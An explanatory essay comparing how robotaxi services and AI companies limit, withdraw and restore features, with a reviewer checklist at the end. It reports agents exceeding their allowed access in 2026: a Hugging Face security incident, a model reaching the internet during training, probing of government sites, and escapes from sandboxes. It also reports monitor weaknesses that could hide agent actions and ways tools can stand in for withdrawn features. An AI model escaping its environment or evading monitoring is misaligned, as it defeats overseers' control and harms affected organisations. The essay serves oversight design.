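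This history counts against the claim that developers can't stage AI features. OpenAI kept code offline, withheld a terminal from Operator and left memory out of its agent, and Anthropic blocked and then reopened a category of websites. In each case the company kept the features apart at a particular point, such as a network connection or a type of session, while customers continued to use both. The weaker cases are launches where a company added a feature to others already in use and published an assessment of the new feature alone. One example is memory in 2024, when OpenAI could easily have stated which existing features it had tested with it.

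## Keeping a system within its step, and stepping back

After a company approves a step, it must keep the system within that step and be able to withdraw the step if something goes wrong. In a robotaxi service, most of the limits take effect before the car gets near them.

### How a robotaxi stays in its domain

The first limit applies when a passenger books a ride. In an older explanation for the public, Waymo wrote that passengers can't choose a destination outside the approved area. Its software also won't plan a route that leaves the geofence, a boundary around the streets the company has mapped in detail, so the car never has to recognise the boundary in traffic. A route planner can exclude freeways in the same way, by treating them as if they didn't exist.

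Waymo can also narrow the driving conditions for many cars at once. After the flooding incident in April, every affected vehicle had its interim limits by the end of the same day, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Another way is to stop dispatching cars to a district, which requires no change to the cars themselves.

Since July 2026, emergency officials in California, such as fire chiefs, have been able to close an area to a company's robotaxis by sending the company a message. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid the area.

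Other conditions, such as fog, can develop during a trip, and the car has to detect them. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, requires a company to list the common conditions its cars can't handle reliably, such as snow, black ice and construction zones. The company must also explain how a car recognises weather bad enough to make it stop, and what the car does when it is outside its domain.

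The system then brings the car to a minimal risk condition. Under California's rules, this means a complete, controlled stop, at a safe distance from moving traffic where practicable, and the car may continue until it finds a suitable place. When a trained driver is on board, Waymo's system also alerts the driver, who can take over and finish the trip.

This last mechanism is the weakest, because it works only if the car recognises that it has left its domain. A company must certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain. That claim is easy to believe when the boundary is a line on a map, but much harder when it is a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

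### California's power to remove one condition

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV announced that it had adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. The rules allow the agency to impose "targeted operational restrictions" on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others later.

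Section 228.22 lets the DMV restrict a permit when a problem doesn't call for suspending or revoking the whole permit. The agency can reduce the number of cars, the hours of operation, or the domain (for example, by area, road type or weather). It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car. If the agency finds an imminent hazard, the restriction can take effect immediately. The freeway order of November 2026 was a restriction of this kind.

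To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rule sets no minimum amount of testing for this, but a company that wants to add a new road type or area normally has to test for at least 25,000 miles in autonomous mode across the intended domain. The DMV can refuse to lift a restriction on less testing than that, but the written rules specify less evidence for regaining a condition than for gaining it. Potter reported that the agency had given no timeline for reviewing Waymo's freeway service.

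The rules also list seven changes that a company must get approved in advance, including new areas, new road types, an increase of more than 15 mph in maximum speed and a new vehicle model. A new software release is not on the list, although the school bus recall concerned one. The DMV has other ways to follow software changes. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the safety case, a company's structured argument that its system is safe, as a document that the company must refine throughout the system's life. The agency also receives operating data every month or quarter and can request information about particular incidents.

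### The counterparts for AI features

For an AI assistant that runs on the company's computers, the nearest thing to the route planner is a server-side switch. The company's server controls which tools the model can call on each request. If the company turns off the browser there, the assistant can't browse for anyone, whatever version of the app they have.

Permissions limit what the tools can reach. An agent might have permission to read a calendar but not to change it, and if the calendar service itself checks this, the limit holds even when the model tries to make a change. Sandboxes and network limits on which outside addresses a program can contact resemble a geofence, because they work even if the model doesn't recognise the boundary.

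Confirmation prompts instead depend on the user, much as a robotaxi test depends on the trained driver in the front seat. But the driver's job is to watch the road, whereas most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

AI companies have an advantage over robotaxi companies in how quickly and widely they can switch off a feature. Waymo can update thousands of cars in a day, but a car on a freeway still has to get off it. An AI company can withdraw a feature from millions of users within minutes, and most conversations can stop mid-sentence without harm. The company loses this advantage if it has published the model for download, because it can't turn off copies on other people's computers.

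The other advantage is that a server can record every page an assistant requested, every program it ran and every message it sent. Engineers can then rerun the same requests on a corrected version and compare the results. Robotaxis also record a great deal, and California requires them to record at least the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, but nobody can repeat the event exactly with the same drivers on the road.

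A log is useful in an emergency only if something reads it in time. After the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents that use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

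OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Up to an hour could therefore pass before the pause, and an agent taking one action every ten seconds, a plausible rate, would take 360 actions in that time. California's two-minute limit for robotaxis is much shorter, but the comparison is a little unfair because in that case an emergency official has already decided there is a problem.

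Stopping an agent also requires something like a minimal risk condition. Suppose an agent is shut off halfway through moving records from one database to another. Some records would then exist in both places and others in only one. Engineers can often prevent this by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do, but grouping doesn't help with an email that has already gone out. For each kind of task, the company should specify what state an interrupted agent must leave things in, and test whether it does so.

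### When one feature stands in for another

Switching off a feature removes an ability only if the assistant has no other way to do the same thing. If an assistant loses its browser but can still run programs with a network connection, it can write a program that fetches web pages. If it loses its memory feature but can write to a file that later sessions can open, it can keep notes there.

Spera's method, described earlier, gives a way to check this. If A is the set of features that are on, and cl(A) is everything the system can eventually do with them, then withdrawing feature f removes ability c only if

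c ∉ cl(A without f)

Suppose an assistant has browsing, memory, code execution, a network connection for its programs, and files that last from one session to the next. The relevant rules are:

- browsing → strangers' text
- code execution + network connection → strangers' text
- memory → details kept between sessions
- code execution + lasting files → details kept between sessions

In this example, switching off any one of the five leaves both abilities intact. To stop strangers' text, the company has to switch off browsing and either code execution or the network connection. To remove both abilities, it has to switch off at least three of the five, and the only set of three that works is browsing, memory and code execution.

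The company generally has to block every route to the ability, and it can often do this with less work by setting one limit that several routes share. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works this way. A reviewer could begin with a table like this one.

| Feature withdrawn | What might stand in for it | A limit that covers both |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Code execution with a network connection, or computer use | One rule for all outgoing requests |
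| Memory | A file, a draft email or a note in a connected app | Clearing or blocking any storage that later sessions can read |
| Code execution | Computer use on a website that runs programs | Blocking such sites |
| Computer use | A program that uses the customer's login | Cancelling the login's access |
| Voice | An uploaded recording, if the assistant accepts audio | The same rules for all audio |

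One road condition can seldom substitute for another. Driving at night, in rain and at airports, in any combination, doesn't put a car on a freeway. But a robotaxi that avoids freeways can still face the same hazard elsewhere. It may spend more time on fast surface roads, where it can encounter a closed lane at 45 mph, and an order about freeways doesn't apply there.

The limits can also fail, as OpenAI found several times in 2026. In July its agents caused the security incident at Hugging Face. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet during training that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also probed government sites in unexpected ways. In such cases, a record of which features were on would not have shown what the agents could do.

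### ChatGPT's browsing in 2023

OpenAI withdrew a single feature cleanly in July 2023. Browse with Bing, which connected ChatGPT to Microsoft's search engine, had been available to paying subscribers for only a few weeks when users noticed that it could show paywalled articles. OpenAI switched it off on 3 July, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023). Digital Trends (2023) quotes the company as saying it did so "out of an abundance of caution" and to "do right by content owners".

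The rest of ChatGPT kept working, with knowledge that ended in September 2021. According to Fortune (2023), users could still reach the live web through third-party extensions or Microsoft's Bing Chat. Withdrawing OpenAI's browsing tool served its purpose, which was to stop the tool from showing paywalled articles, but it would have been a poor way to keep ChatGPT off the web altogether.

When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's browsing tool, the material it had retrieved probably left little behind outside users' saved conversations, because ChatGPT had no memory feature yet. A company withdrawing browsing from a current assistant would also have to consider any memories that came from web pages.

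About three months later, OpenAI turned browsing back on, as Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago* reported. Paying and enterprise customers got it first. OpenAI announced the return on social media without a blog post, so the public learned little about how it had corrected the feature. That much disclosure may have been enough for a problem with paywalls.

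### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's withdrawals in 2026 were broader and affected its own research, not a product. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused its frontier models' work in research clusters wherever that work could run code or use tools that reach the internet, rather than removing only one of those abilities. It later restored a more limited and secure way of running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for OpenAI to upgrade their environments, and it was moving safety research to the new environments first.

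That is a careful way to restore a step. OpenAI withdrew code execution as a whole, but only particular workloads came back, in an environment with stronger isolation, tighter network limits and fewer standing privileges.

The pause that began in September covered even more. OpenAI stopped the training run in which the model had reached the internet, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a model after training. OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking its own system to find weaknesses, before ending the pause.

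OpenAI assumed in its safety case for the run that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, so withdrawing only the search tool would have made little sense, because that tool was not what limited the model's internet access.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access, while The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the access as restricted. In both accounts, the models got their tools back with less internet access than before. The Tribune mentions internal inference as the other activity that resumed, so the pause seems not to have taken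 tools away from customers.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways out, including through previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI made repairs. According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is weaker than claiming that no route exists, and it depends on the monitors working.

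Outside evidence gives some reason for caution about the monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

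Stepping back could not undo everything. OpenAI chose not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the training signal had correctly penalised what it did. Switching off a tool does not remove what a model has learned with it. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and a pause does not reverse the effects on them.

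Product features leave similar traces on a smaller scale. If a company withdraws computer use, its customers' accounts on other services may still be connected to the assistant, because the access those services granted lasts until someone cancels it. Orders and messages also remain, as does any false "fact" the assistant saved. The assistant could act on that "fact" if the company restored the feature without deleting it from memory.

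### What a reviewer should see before a step returns

Someone who has to decide whether to restore a road condition or an AI feature could ask for the following.

1. An explanation of the failure that is specific enough to be wrong. Waymo's June filing gave two possible causes, and a reviewer would want to know how many incidents had each, because the repairs are different.

2. A precise description of what will return. This may be less than what the company withdrew, for example freeways by day in two cities, or browsing limited to a list of sites. It should name the software or model version.

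3. Enough successful trials to support the claimed rate. If the old failure rate had been one in 290 freeway construction zones, the hypothetical figure used earlier, and the company claimed a tenfold improvement, it would need about 8,700 passages without a failure for 95% confidence. Many could take place in simulation, if the company can show that the simulation would have reproduced the original incidents.

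4. The near misses as well as the failures. California no longer collects reports of every takeover by a test driver, because many were precautionary, and now concentrates on system failures. That is sensible for routine reporting. But if a test driver brakes just before the first cone, the reviewer needs to know what the car would have done next.

5. New tests of everything that shares the repair. A change that makes cars more cautious near cones on freeways could make them stop needlessly on side streets, and a filter for web pages could also affect email. The tests should include the combinations that the returning step will complete.

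6. A check for stand-ins. The company should show that the ability was really gone during the withdrawal, by trying to obtain it through the remaining features. If testers could still fetch web pages while browsing was off, the period without incidents is not evidence about the withdrawal.

7. An account of what the withdrawn step left behind. For an AI feature, this means the stored memories, lasting files, scheduled tasks and connected accounts from the faulty period, and whether the company has cleared them, reviewed them or left them alone. A robotaxi company has less to clear, but it should check that temporary map changes and weather limits are either still needed or gone.

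8. A test of the alarm. The reviewer can have the company stage a harmless violation without warning its monitoring team, then measure how long it takes to notice and to stop the system. The agent must not be able to alter the log or hide actions from it.

9. Confirmation of the repairs by someone outside the company, or a clear statement that nobody outside has checked. If a fix has failed before, as Waymo's June software did, this should be a condition of restoring the step.

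10. A plan for the first weeks. The company should begin with few cars or users, keep trained drivers or human approval in place at first, and write down in advance what would make it withdraw the step again and who can order that at three in the morning.
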